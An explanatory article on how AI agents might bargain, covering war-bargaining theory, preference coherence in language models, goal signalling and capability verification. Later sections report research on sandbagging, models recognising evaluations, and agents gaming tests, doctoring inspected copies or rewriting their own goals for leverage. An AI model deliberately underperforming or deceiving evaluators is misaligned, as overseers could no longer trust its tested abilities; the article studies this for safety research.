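# How Two AI Agents Should Compare Goals, Capabilities and Power Before They Negotiate

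## Why two AI agents might fight when a deal would suit both

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Two agents that serve different people, or have different goals of their own, will sometimes want the same thing, such as a block of computing time, a contract or a piece of territory. They can agree to divide it or fight over it, but a fight usually uses up part of it. Game theorists, political scientists and AI safety researchers study when such agents reach agreement, and what each needs to know beforehand about the other's goals, capabilities and power.

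"Fight" here covers more than violence. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts an outcome as conflict if the agents' interests partly clash and some other outcome would have left one of them better off and nobody worse off. The conflicts that matter most are those in which every agent involved would have preferred some other available outcome.

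### A resource worth 100

Suppose agents A and B contest a resource worth 100 units of utility to whichever of them holds it. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each agent's utility by 10. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's goals, including how the agent weighs risks. Both agents are risk-neutral, so a 60% chance of 100 is worth the same to A as a certain 60.

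Fighting is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Each figure is what that agent can expect to get from its outside option, meaning what it does if bargaining fails. Together the two payoffs form the disagreement point. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both agents better off than a fight would. That interval is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the total value that fighting would destroy.

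The political scientist Fearon (1995) proved the general result for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If the whole prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are cA and cB, then any deal that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is better for both sides than fighting. The proof assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The costs are relative to the stakes, so an agent that cares little about the resource bargains like one with very high costs of fighting.

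A expects to come out 50 ahead by fighting, but it would rather have 55 without a fight. War therefore can't be explained just by saying, as people often do, that each side expected to gain more by fighting than fighting would cost. We still need to explain why the agents don't find one of the deals in the range, or don't keep to it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing, private information and the inability to commit, and considers a third, indivisible stakes, possible but weak. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, extend the list to AI systems and add miscoordination.

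### Private information

Private information is what an agent knows about its own goals or strength that the other does not. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. Each now expects 60 from a fight, and no division of 100 gives both 60. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from evidence that only one side holds.

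Two agents may also fight when they agree on their relative strength but one is unsure what fighting would cost the other. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 100, and both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. A thinks fighting is equally likely to cost B 10 or 35, so B will accept no less than 30 in the first case and no less than 5 in the second. A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case. A demand for 95 has an even chance of being accepted and otherwise starts a fight, which is worth 50 to A, so it averages 72.5. A therefore does better by demanding 95, and half the time the two agents fight over something they could have split. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the agent that makes it.

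B can't convince A just by saying that its cost is 10, because a B whose cost was 35 would say the same. Making the claim doesn't itself change B's payoff, and A would demand less if it believed it. In Fearon's model, an equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each agent such that neither gains by changing its own alone. In every equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the announcement doesn't change the risk of war. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. They are a practical concern for today's software too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, gives the example of an agent that misreports its need for a shared resource.

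A signal is informative if a weaker or less determined agent would not have been willing to send it. States mobilise troops to send such a signal, for instance. But mobilisation is informative largely because it carries a real risk of war, so trying to clear up the uncertainty can itself start the fight.

Fearon's best historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Most historians who have looked closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Japan would have gained nothing by telling the Russians how good its army was, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI agent whose main advantage was an unpatched flaw in the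 other's software would face the same difficulty, because proving its strength would show the other agent what to fix.

Disclosing information requires trust that the other side will not exploit it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that parties cannot credibly commit to this once they have seen the information, and that the problem is worse among AI agents because they can process and exploit information at scale.

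### Promises that would not hold

An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct and others have reason to believe it will stay bound. Without such commitments, a deal can fail even between agents that have no secrets from each other.

An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal over the same resource. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks by surprise but only 0.45 when B does, A will keep the peace only for 65 or more (75 minus 10), and B only for 45 or more (55 minus 10). These demands add up to 110, more than the 100 available. Some splits are still better for both agents than an open fight, but under any of them at least one agent would gain by attacking first. In Fearon's general version, no peaceful split enforces itself once the swing in the odds between striking first and striking second (0.30 here) exceeds the combined costs of fighting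 (0.20). Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a successful surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been large enough to rule out every deal that both sides would prefer to war. He thinks they more often narrow the range of such deals and make other problems harder to solve. How large these advantages would be between AI systems is an open question.

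He takes shifts in power more seriously as a cause of fighting. Suppose the resource yields 100 in each of ten periods, one fight settles ownership for good, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after the first period. If B fights at once, it can expect 390 (40% of 1,000, minus 10 lost in the fight). If B waits, A can hand over at most the full 100 in the first period. After that A is stronger and needs to leave B only what B could expect from fighting then, which is 260 (30% of 900, minus 10). Waiting therefore brings B at most 360, so B attacks at once.

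A steady 60–40 split would have given A 600 and B 400, which is 10 more for each than fighting. A would gladly promise that split at the start, but from the second period on it would be willing to break the promise, and B can foresee this. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because either agent is greedy or misinformed.

Powell shows that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over assets that confer strength share a cause. In each, power shifts too far and too fast for any believable promise to compensate. Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues note, so an AI agent's strength might grow much faster than a state's. If it does, this cause of conflict could matter more among AI agents than it has among governments.

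Powell also gives a reason not to expect too much from better information. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in the late 1930s, it became surer that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. Fighters in long civil wars usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well after a few years, but they keep fighting. Two AI agents that compared goals and power accurately would remove one cause of conflict, but they might also find that neither could trust the deal they had hoped for.

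### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince would take the Spanish throne. If the whole resource must go to either A or B, they can't agree on a split between 50 and 70.

Fearon himself thinks indivisibility rarely explains much. One side can take the object and compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war, because a fight over an indivisible object is already a lottery, but one that harms both sides. If A and B replace the fight with a harmless draw that A wins 60% of the time, A's expected payoff rises from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40. *Cooperation, Conflict,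 and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) adapts the idea by having both sides run a war simulator they trust and award the territory to whichever side wins the simulation.

Suppose B loses the lottery. It now holds nothing, and a real fight is still worth 30 to it, so B will fight unless something binds it to the result. A knew this before agreeing to the lottery. Powell therefore seems right that the problem of indivisibility is a problem of commitment.

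### Miscoordination

Even if the agents have no secrets, can bind themselves, and face a divisible prize, they still have to settle on one deal. A prefers to get 70, B prefers that A get 50, and every split in between is an equilibrium, because if each expects the other to insist on its part of that split, neither gains by asking for more or less. A might demand 65 while B demands 45. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but together they come to 110, which is more than the whole prize. If neither agent can retreat, they fight. A fight becomes more likely if each hurries to fix its demand before the other does, which is known as a commitment race.

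Theorists disagree about how much this explains. Fearon thinks that two states with a pure coordination problem could solve it by talking. Powell considers coordination failure a weak explanation at best, since it requires the parties to settle into a pattern when another available one would be better for both. But their examples are games like the stag hunt, in which both players want the same outcome and only have to trust each other. A and B want different outcomes, a case for which Clifton's 2020 agenda uses the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, each would rather the other swerved, and they can crash if each expects the other to give way. Talking helps less when the dispute is over who gives way.

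### Why very capable agents might still fail

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni start from the expectation that agents clever enough to wage a ruinous conflict would also be clever enough to avoid it. In the introduction to the Center on Long-Term Risk sequence, they identify only two ways that AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level) could end up in conflict. Either no available outcome is better for all of them than conflict, as might happen if one agent wanted conflict for its own sake, or they are capable of getting into a costly fight but not of getting out of one.

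They give three reasons to take the second possibility seriously. One is that an agent able to wait, investigate and disclose may still expect to do better by binding itself early. Another is that agents may become able to do great damage, or make threats they cannot withdraw, before they can prove anything to each other. The third is that showing another agent a very large system's goals, or what it would do, could take more computation than either side can spare.

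Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that bargaining under uncertainty fails because of the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem by default. In the example of B's hidden costs, for instance, A gambled because it had calculated correctly.

Machines have some advantages over states. An AI system could commit itself to erasing what it has learned, whereas people cannot forget at will. In principle, another agent can read its code or run it to see what it does. AI systems might also search through more possible deals, monitor agreements or act as mediators. These abilities can also do harm, because an agent that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat.

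### From theories of war to cooperative AI

Clifton's agenda, published in January 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, brought the bargaining theory of war into AI safety. It identified three things machines could change: how well agents can commit, whether they can modify themselves or build successors, and how well they can model one another. Clifton also warned that the theory might fit badly, because a system with people in the loop, or one whose training produced a mix of rules of thumb, may not behave like an agent with a well-defined utility function.

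In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues) proposed cooperation as a research field of its own. It distinguished the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its human principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between two or more principals. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because two agents can each be perfectly loyal to their owners and still fight if the owners' interests clash. The paper named understanding other agents, communication, commitment and institutions as the field's core topics. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogued multi-agent risks and treated information asymmetries and commitment problems as separate sources of failure, much as Fearon had done.

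None of these works contains an agreed procedure for a first meeting between two agents that know little about each other. Hammond and colleagues say many results on commitment and mutual transparency are still very much theoretical, and list practical mechanisms for trust between agents as an open problem. Newer work models or tests parts of such a meeting. For instance, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether self-interested language-model agents cooperate in a bargaining task.

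DiGiovanni's 2026 model comes closest to covering the whole encounter because it includes a phase before bargaining starts. In that phase, each agent decides which commitments to make and when, what to learn about the other's commitments before making its own, and how to prepare, perhaps by developing new ways to commit. Each agent makes these decisions while uncertain about what the other is deciding. The model describes these choices, but it is not a protocol that two strangers could follow.

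## Terminal goals: what an agent can state and what it can show

An agent's terminal goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Much of what an agent visibly pursues is only a means to them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) summarises a standard argument that agents with almost any terminal goal will want to survive and improve themselves, because both help with nearly everything else. So if B sees A gathering computing time, B learns little about A's terminal goals.

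Whether a goal is terminal or instrumental matters in a negotiation because an agent may accept a substitute for something it wants only as a means. If A wants the contested resource only to finish a job by Friday, B can offer to do the job or to lend A the resource until then. If A wants to hold the resource for its own sake, neither offer is worth much to it.

An agent that works for someone also has a principal's instructions, which may differ from what the agent actually pursues. Even a loyal agent has to estimate what its principal wants, and its estimates may be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six language models judge a person's preferences numerically, for instance by estimating what the person would pay for an item. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the judgments contained large inconsistencies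 that no single utility function could reproduce. The preferences an agent states when asked may match neither its instructions nor its conduct.

### What the other agent needs to know

To find a deal, B needs to know how A ranks the possible outcomes, how willing A is to take risks, and how bad a fight would be for A compared with the alternatives. B doesn't need a full account of A's values.

An agent's ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict which deals it will accept, because its attitude to risk also matters. In the earlier example, A and B contest a resource worth 100, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting lowers each agent's utility by 10. A risk-neutral A accepts any share above 50. Suppose instead, with the same odds and the same loss from fighting, that a share x gives A a utility of 10√x, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. This A is risk-averse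 and values a fight the same as a certain share of 25. If a share x gives A a utility of x²/100, A is risk-seeking and needs at least 70.7. B will not let A have more than 70, so no split suits both. All three versions of A prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so they rank the shares identically.

If A is risk-seeking, A and B could still replace the fight with the harmless lottery described earlier, which both would prefer. B can therefore use A's attitude to risk to decide what kind of deal to offer, as well as how much.

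Utility numbers also have no natural unit. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, two utility functions represent the same preferences under expected utility if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if A says a fight would lower its utility by 10, the number is meaningless to B until B knows the scale. It would be more useful for B to know what guaranteed share A considers exactly as good as a fight, but that is also the number A has most reason to exaggerate.

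### Spite and other preferences that shrink the bargaining range

Risk-seeking and spite are among the traits that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call conflict-prone preferences, because they shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes vengefulness but excludes punishment meant only to deter future harm.

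A spiteful agent minds a destructive fight less because the other side's losses partly make up for its own. Suppose A and B are risk-neutral again, but each values an outcome at its own payoff minus half of the other's. A now needs at least 56.7 instead of 50, and B will let A have at most 63.3 instead of 70, so the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each subtracted all of the other's payoff, the only deal both would accept would give A 60, and neither would prefer it to fighting.

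An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. Two such agents with different favourites will fight as if they had committed to incompatible demands, though neither chose to. Clifton and colleagues consider these extremes unlikely. Milder versions still matter, because a narrow range of acceptable settlements leaves less room for error when the agents are also unsure of each other's strength or unable to make binding commitments.

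Training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent can succeed by hurting the others. An agent that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it hurts them. Macé and colleagues also describe a toy case in which agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment. Because no agent defects, none carries out the punishment during training, so training never corrects its harshness.

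Spite can also help an agent, because others may concede more to an agent they believe is spiteful. Removing the spite might therefore lead to worse deals for the agent. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may know too little about its preferences to react. This reason would be weaker if agents could easily inspect each other's goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

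### Will there be a utility function to disclose?

Disclosing goals would be simplest if each agent contained an explicit utility function that the other could read. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AIs will contain one.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a common reason to expect agents to at least behave like utility maximisers. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. Competition may therefore favour agents without cyclic preferences, even if nobody designed them that way. However, the classical theory assumes unlimited computation, which is a serious drawback.

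An agent can also behave like a maximiser without containing a readable utility function. Bushnaq points out in a forum comment that the theorems behind this argument do not require an agent's algorithms to represent its preferences explicitly. In another forum debate about how well AIs might coordinate, a participant objected that an AI's utility function might be somewhere inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

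Wei Dai replied that the AI would only have to isolate the part of its network that encodes its goals, not write them down. Two AIs could then optimise a weighted average of the outputs of those parts. If an AI's goals were too entangled with everything else to isolate, Dai saw no clear reason why other AIs, nearly as intelligent, could not have goals that separate cleanly. Those AIs could merge and coordinate better, so they would outcompete the rest.

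This reply assumes that an agent can have separable goals without losing much capability, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that being able to cooperate is an advantage. Another participant doubted this, since in evolution an organism can do well by taking the benefits of cooperation and giving nothing back. Dai answered that the argument was about cooperation that some mechanism makes mutual. Even if Dai is right, this is a prediction about which agents will eventually prevail, and it doesn't help two agents that meet before then. A would also have to show B that the part it had isolated really controls what A does.

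### How consistent language models' preferences are

Language models are the agents that researchers can test today. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined whether their choices fit a utility function and concluded that the models form coherent value systems, which grow stronger as the models get larger. Several studies from 2026 complicate this conclusion.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reproduced the basic result. Utility rankings fitted to the choices of seven models correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its work was selected as the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was attached preferred the work done for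 the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. An agent that learned such a model's ranking would know how the model answers questions about outcomes, but not which outcomes it would work harder to bring about.

The rankings also look less coherent when researchers vary the options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often. On average this held in only 59.5% of the sequences, and in 80.1% for the best model, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences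 did rise overall. But the models understood which versions were better, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of an outcome directly. In a negotiation, an agent like this might turn down an offer slightly better than one it would have accepted.

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 and found that reasoning made all of them more coherent. They also found that the middle size was more coherent than the largest, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. However, they caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

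A model may even act on several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, put repeated pairwise choices to seven open-weight models. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the overall pattern of such cycles, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. If a model works this way, asking it once what it prefers may reveal only one of its rankings. But the models also produced cycles when they compared the half-lives of isotopes, which is a question of fact, so several rankings need not mean several sets of values.

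*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a bargaining situation. Three models gave a partner's payoff about the same weight as their own when they answered standard questions about dividing money. But they gave it almost no weight in three games where they had to balance their own earnings against a partner's and against the environment. An agent that interviewed one of these models before playing against it would have expected far too much generosity.

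Instructions shifted the models' behaviour. On a scale where 0 means caring only about one's own payoff and 1 only about the partner's, models told to be at 0 averaged 0.05 in the games, and those told to be at 1 averaged 0.93. Trade-offs between goals were less consistent. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. A principal's instructions may therefore be a fair guide to an agent's broad priorities, but a poorer guide to how much of one thing it will give up for another, which a bargain depends on.

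### Why behaviour alone may not reveal goals

B may be unable to work out A's goals by watching what A does instead of relying on what A says, however long B watches. Clifton's working paper *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) explains that different combinations of goals, beliefs and decision procedures can produce exactly the same behaviour in a given setting. B then can't tell them apart with any amount of data from that setting.

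Clifton uses the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a split of some money and a Responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the pot is 100, a Responder that always rejects offers below 20 may dislike unfair treatment for its own sake, in which case fairness is a terminal goal. Or it may reject unfair offers as a means of building a reputation that will bring better offers later.

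In Clifton's model, the Responder rejects an unfair offer worth less than F + I, where F is how much the Responder minds the unfairness and I is what it expects to gain later by refusing. One hypothesis sets F at 15 and I at 5, and the other sets F at 5 and I at 15. F + I is 20 under both, so they predict the same choices in every game the Proposer has seen.

Now suppose the two play only once, and both know it. I drops out of the calculation, so the Responder will accept anything above 15 under the first hypothesis and anything above 5 under the second. A Proposer who gives the second hypothesis a 90% chance expects about 85.5 from offering just over 5 and about 85 from offering just over 15, so it makes the lower offer. If the first hypothesis is true, the Responder refuses and both get nothing.

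Clifton admits to choosing a starting belief that favours the bad outcome. With these numbers, the Proposer makes the mistake only if it is at least 89.5% confident in the wrong hypothesis, but past games will never correct that confidence. Simplicity isn't a reliable guide either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, which is not the explanation we want.

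Varying the situation can help. A single anonymous game would separate Clifton's two hypotheses, because reputation doesn't matter there. Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the stakes and the partner's strategy, and estimated the models' preferences together with their tendency to plan only one step ahead, discount the future, repeat themselves or choose at random. Their estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. However, they told each model exactly how its partner would play, so they didn't have to infer what the model believed about its partner. They also assumed from the start that models probably act close to optimally. An agent meeting a stranger would have to make similar assumptions without the controlled conditions, and the stranger might be trying to mislead it.

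### Goals adopted to get a better deal

Agents usually have reason to protect their terminal goals. An agent that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and will normally decide against it. Miller and colleagues study the exceptions. Changing its goals can help an agent achieve its old ones if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the change.

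Suppose two agents, A and B, must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If A visibly alters itself so that any share below $80 would be terrible for it, B will probably let it have $80. If B has made the same change, both get nothing. A could also make its promises believable by visibly making itself very averse to breaking them. An agent can also change its goals defensively, by adopting a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what its principal cares about.

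If the change is real, B has to deal with A's new goals, whatever A's reasons for adopting them. But B will have difficulty knowing whether they will last. Before changing itself, A might hide a program near its own code that will later restore its old goals. The changed A would not want its old goals restored, so it would have to use resources to search for such a program, and B would have to allow for the chance that A missed it.

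Goals can also drift through a series of voluntary changes. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser, after which each gives equal weight to both goals. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and agree to adopt its goals to avoid a war. Each change looks worthwhile by the goals held at the time, yet the first agent ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It could prevent this by making sure it would refuse any later change that is bad by its original goals. But a partner may not trust an agent whose old goals still influence which changes it will accept.

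### Costly signals of intent

If A can't prove its goals, it may still be able to signal them by doing something that an agent with worse goals would not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses four such signals, which differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether keeping its promise spares it that loss. The paper models states rather than AI agents, and examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

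| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | None | The upkeep of a foreign military base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Recovers the cost | A deposit held in escrow |

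Suppose A and B have agreed on a 60–40 split, but A will soon be strong enough to take everything. A restrained A would keep to the split, while an aggressive A would later seize B's 40. If B attacks now, A can expect only 50. Winning B's trust is therefore worth 10 to a restrained A (60 instead of 50) and 50 to an aggressive A (100 instead of 50). An aggressive A will accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would, so accepting one doesn't show B that A is restrained. Installment costs fail to show this for the same reason.

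If A puts 45 in escrow and forfeits it by breaking the agreement, A would lose more than it gained by seizing B's 40, so even an aggressive A will keep its word. B can therefore rely on the agreement without knowing what A wants. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs, such as this deposit, among the more promising of these signals. But the deposit has to exceed what A could gain by cheating, so 45 is useless if A's growing strength makes B's share worth 4,000 to A. The escrow holder must also be someone A cannot later overpower.

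Tying hands works only if others can punish a broken promise, and a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful may not care what they think. Miller and colleagues give another reason to doubt that it would work for AI. An agent that can rewrite its goals can betray one partner and then visibly make itself trustworthy for the next, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation.

Patell and Guest also warn that a state's intentions may change after it sends the signal, because new leaders take over or power changes the existing ones. An AI agent could change faster, through retraining or by modifying itself.

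Reassurance doesn't have to be complete, however. In this example, B gets 30 if it attacks at once. If it waits, it gets 40 if A is restrained and nothing if A is aggressive. B therefore does better to wait if it is more than 75% confident that A will keep the agreement.

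## Capabilities: how one agent can check what another can do

A capability is something an agent can do, such as translating a contract, running a power grid or breaking into a server. Whatever A wants, B has two reasons to find out what A can do. B needs to know whether A can deliver its part of a deal, and if they don't reach a deal, A's capabilities would strongly affect the outcome of any fight.

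### Identity, permission and ability

Suppose A says it is a shipping company's purchasing agent with authority to spend $50,000, and offers to reroute 200 containers overnight. B can check A's identity with a digital signature and its spending authority with a signed statement from the company. Neither check shows whether A can reroute any containers. Watching A reroute all 200 would show that it can, but not that it is who it claims to be or that it is allowed to spend the company's money. In a conflict, B would also have to consider abilities that A has no permission to use and would not disclose.

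*Requirements for Agent Session Establishment, Capability Negotiation, and Sessionless Interaction* (Feng, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) circulates for at most six months at a time and that a later document may replace. Under its proposed requirements, two agents first authenticate each other, then declare their capabilities and agree which ones the session will cover. Permission to use a capability is a separate step, and the agent that grants it can restrict or withdraw it later. Feng treats every declared capability as a claim, so two agents that accept each other's declarations have not established that either one has the capabilities it declared or will still have them later.

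### What agents exchange at first contact

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). An A2A agent lists its skills and connection details in an "agent card", a short file it publishes at a standard address on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists cryptographic signatures as optional.

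A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so an agent that reads its card can't see its model, memory, tools or plans. Ghumare describes the card's list of example tasks as closer to product copy than documentation. The list may be enough for a customer who can try another supplier if the first fails, but a rival learns almost nothing from it.

Somoza (2026), in *Agent Trust Negotiation*, proposes a fuller exchange. This is also an Internet-Draft, and the May 2026 version had an expiry date of 30 November. It defines four signed documents:

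- A capability manifest sets out what the agent is willing to do, on what conditions, and what it refuses to do.
- A delegation chain traces the agent's authority back to a person or organisation. Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they received.
- A provenance attestation gives evidence about the agent's software, the model it runs and the environment it runs in.
- A session receipt records what the two agents agreed.

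The agents then work out where their manifests overlap. If one asks to make 1,000 requests a minute and the other allows 500, the session limit is 500. The whole handshake has to finish within 30 seconds.

The provenance attestation comes closest to evidence of capability. It can include a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. If B had already tested a model with the same hash, it would know something about what A can do before A did anything. But A's tools, data and computing power also affect what it can do, and Somoza makes every part of the attestation optional.

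Somoza calls the manifest a "declaration of willingness" and treats evidence about behaviour and reputation as out of scope. A hijacked agent could also keep presenting valid documents from before the attack. The signatures help an agent prove afterwards that the other broke its word, but this is useful only if someone can still punish the offender. B therefore needs another way to check what A can do.

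| Method | What it can establish | What it gives away | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration or test | The agent managed this task on this occasion | The ability, and perhaps the technique | Hold back, get hidden help or prepare for a known test |
| Track record | Someone using this identity did this before | Past clients and methods | Show only the successes, or start again under a new name |
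| Inspection of code or weights | What the inspected program would do | Nearly everything, including weaknesses | Hand over a doctored copy, or run other programs in secret |
| Interpretability | What the model's internal activity suggests it knows or intends | As much as inspection does | Train the model so that the tools misread it |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular program produced a particular output | Very little | Prove something true but irrelevant |
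| Secure hardware | Particular code is running in a sealed environment | Only the agreed output, if the seal holds | Attack the hardware |

### Tests, and agents that hold back

A passed test is better evidence of what an agent can do than a failed one. If A decrypts a file for B, then A can decrypt such files, perhaps with hidden help. If A fails, it may be unable to decrypt the file or may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent planning a surprise attack would have a reason to sandbag.

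*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained two of five language models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

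Training on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to bring both sandbaggers back to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not matter much to B, which mainly needs to know what A can do at full strength, not whether A was deceiving anyone. The harder problem is that B needs a copy of A to train it, and a rival is unlikely to hand one over. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that underperform because of their own goals may be harder to restore than models trained to underperform.

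The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because an agent negotiating on someone's behalf might well be prompted to sandbag.

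Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. A model that recognises a test can hold back, or use what it knows about the test to score higher than its ability warrants. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research problem, guessed which benchmark it came from.

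It's less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

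When A gives B a demonstration, A knows it is being tested. A's ability to recognize a test matters more when B tries to watch A unnoticed or runs a copy of A in private. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends that auditors report a restricted claim instead of a plain score. B could likewise record only that A achieved at least a certain result on a certain date, while knowing that B was watching.

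A long track record of ordinary work avoids some of these problems, because an agent that held back for years would lose a lot of business. However, B has to be sure it is dealing with the agent that earned the record. A signature shows that A holds the same key as before, but the model behind it may have changed. B also can't learn much about how A would do in a fight from its years of rerouting containers.

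### Looking inside the other agent

B could instead ask to see A's code or weights, but it would need to verify that A actually runs what it hands over. Contributors to the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggest ways to do this. Max H points out that what A runs is a fact about the physical world, which B could investigate like any other, for instance by reading the memory of A's machine. PaulK suggests that A keep detailed logs, so that B can arrive at any time and check that they match both the code and A's observed behaviour.

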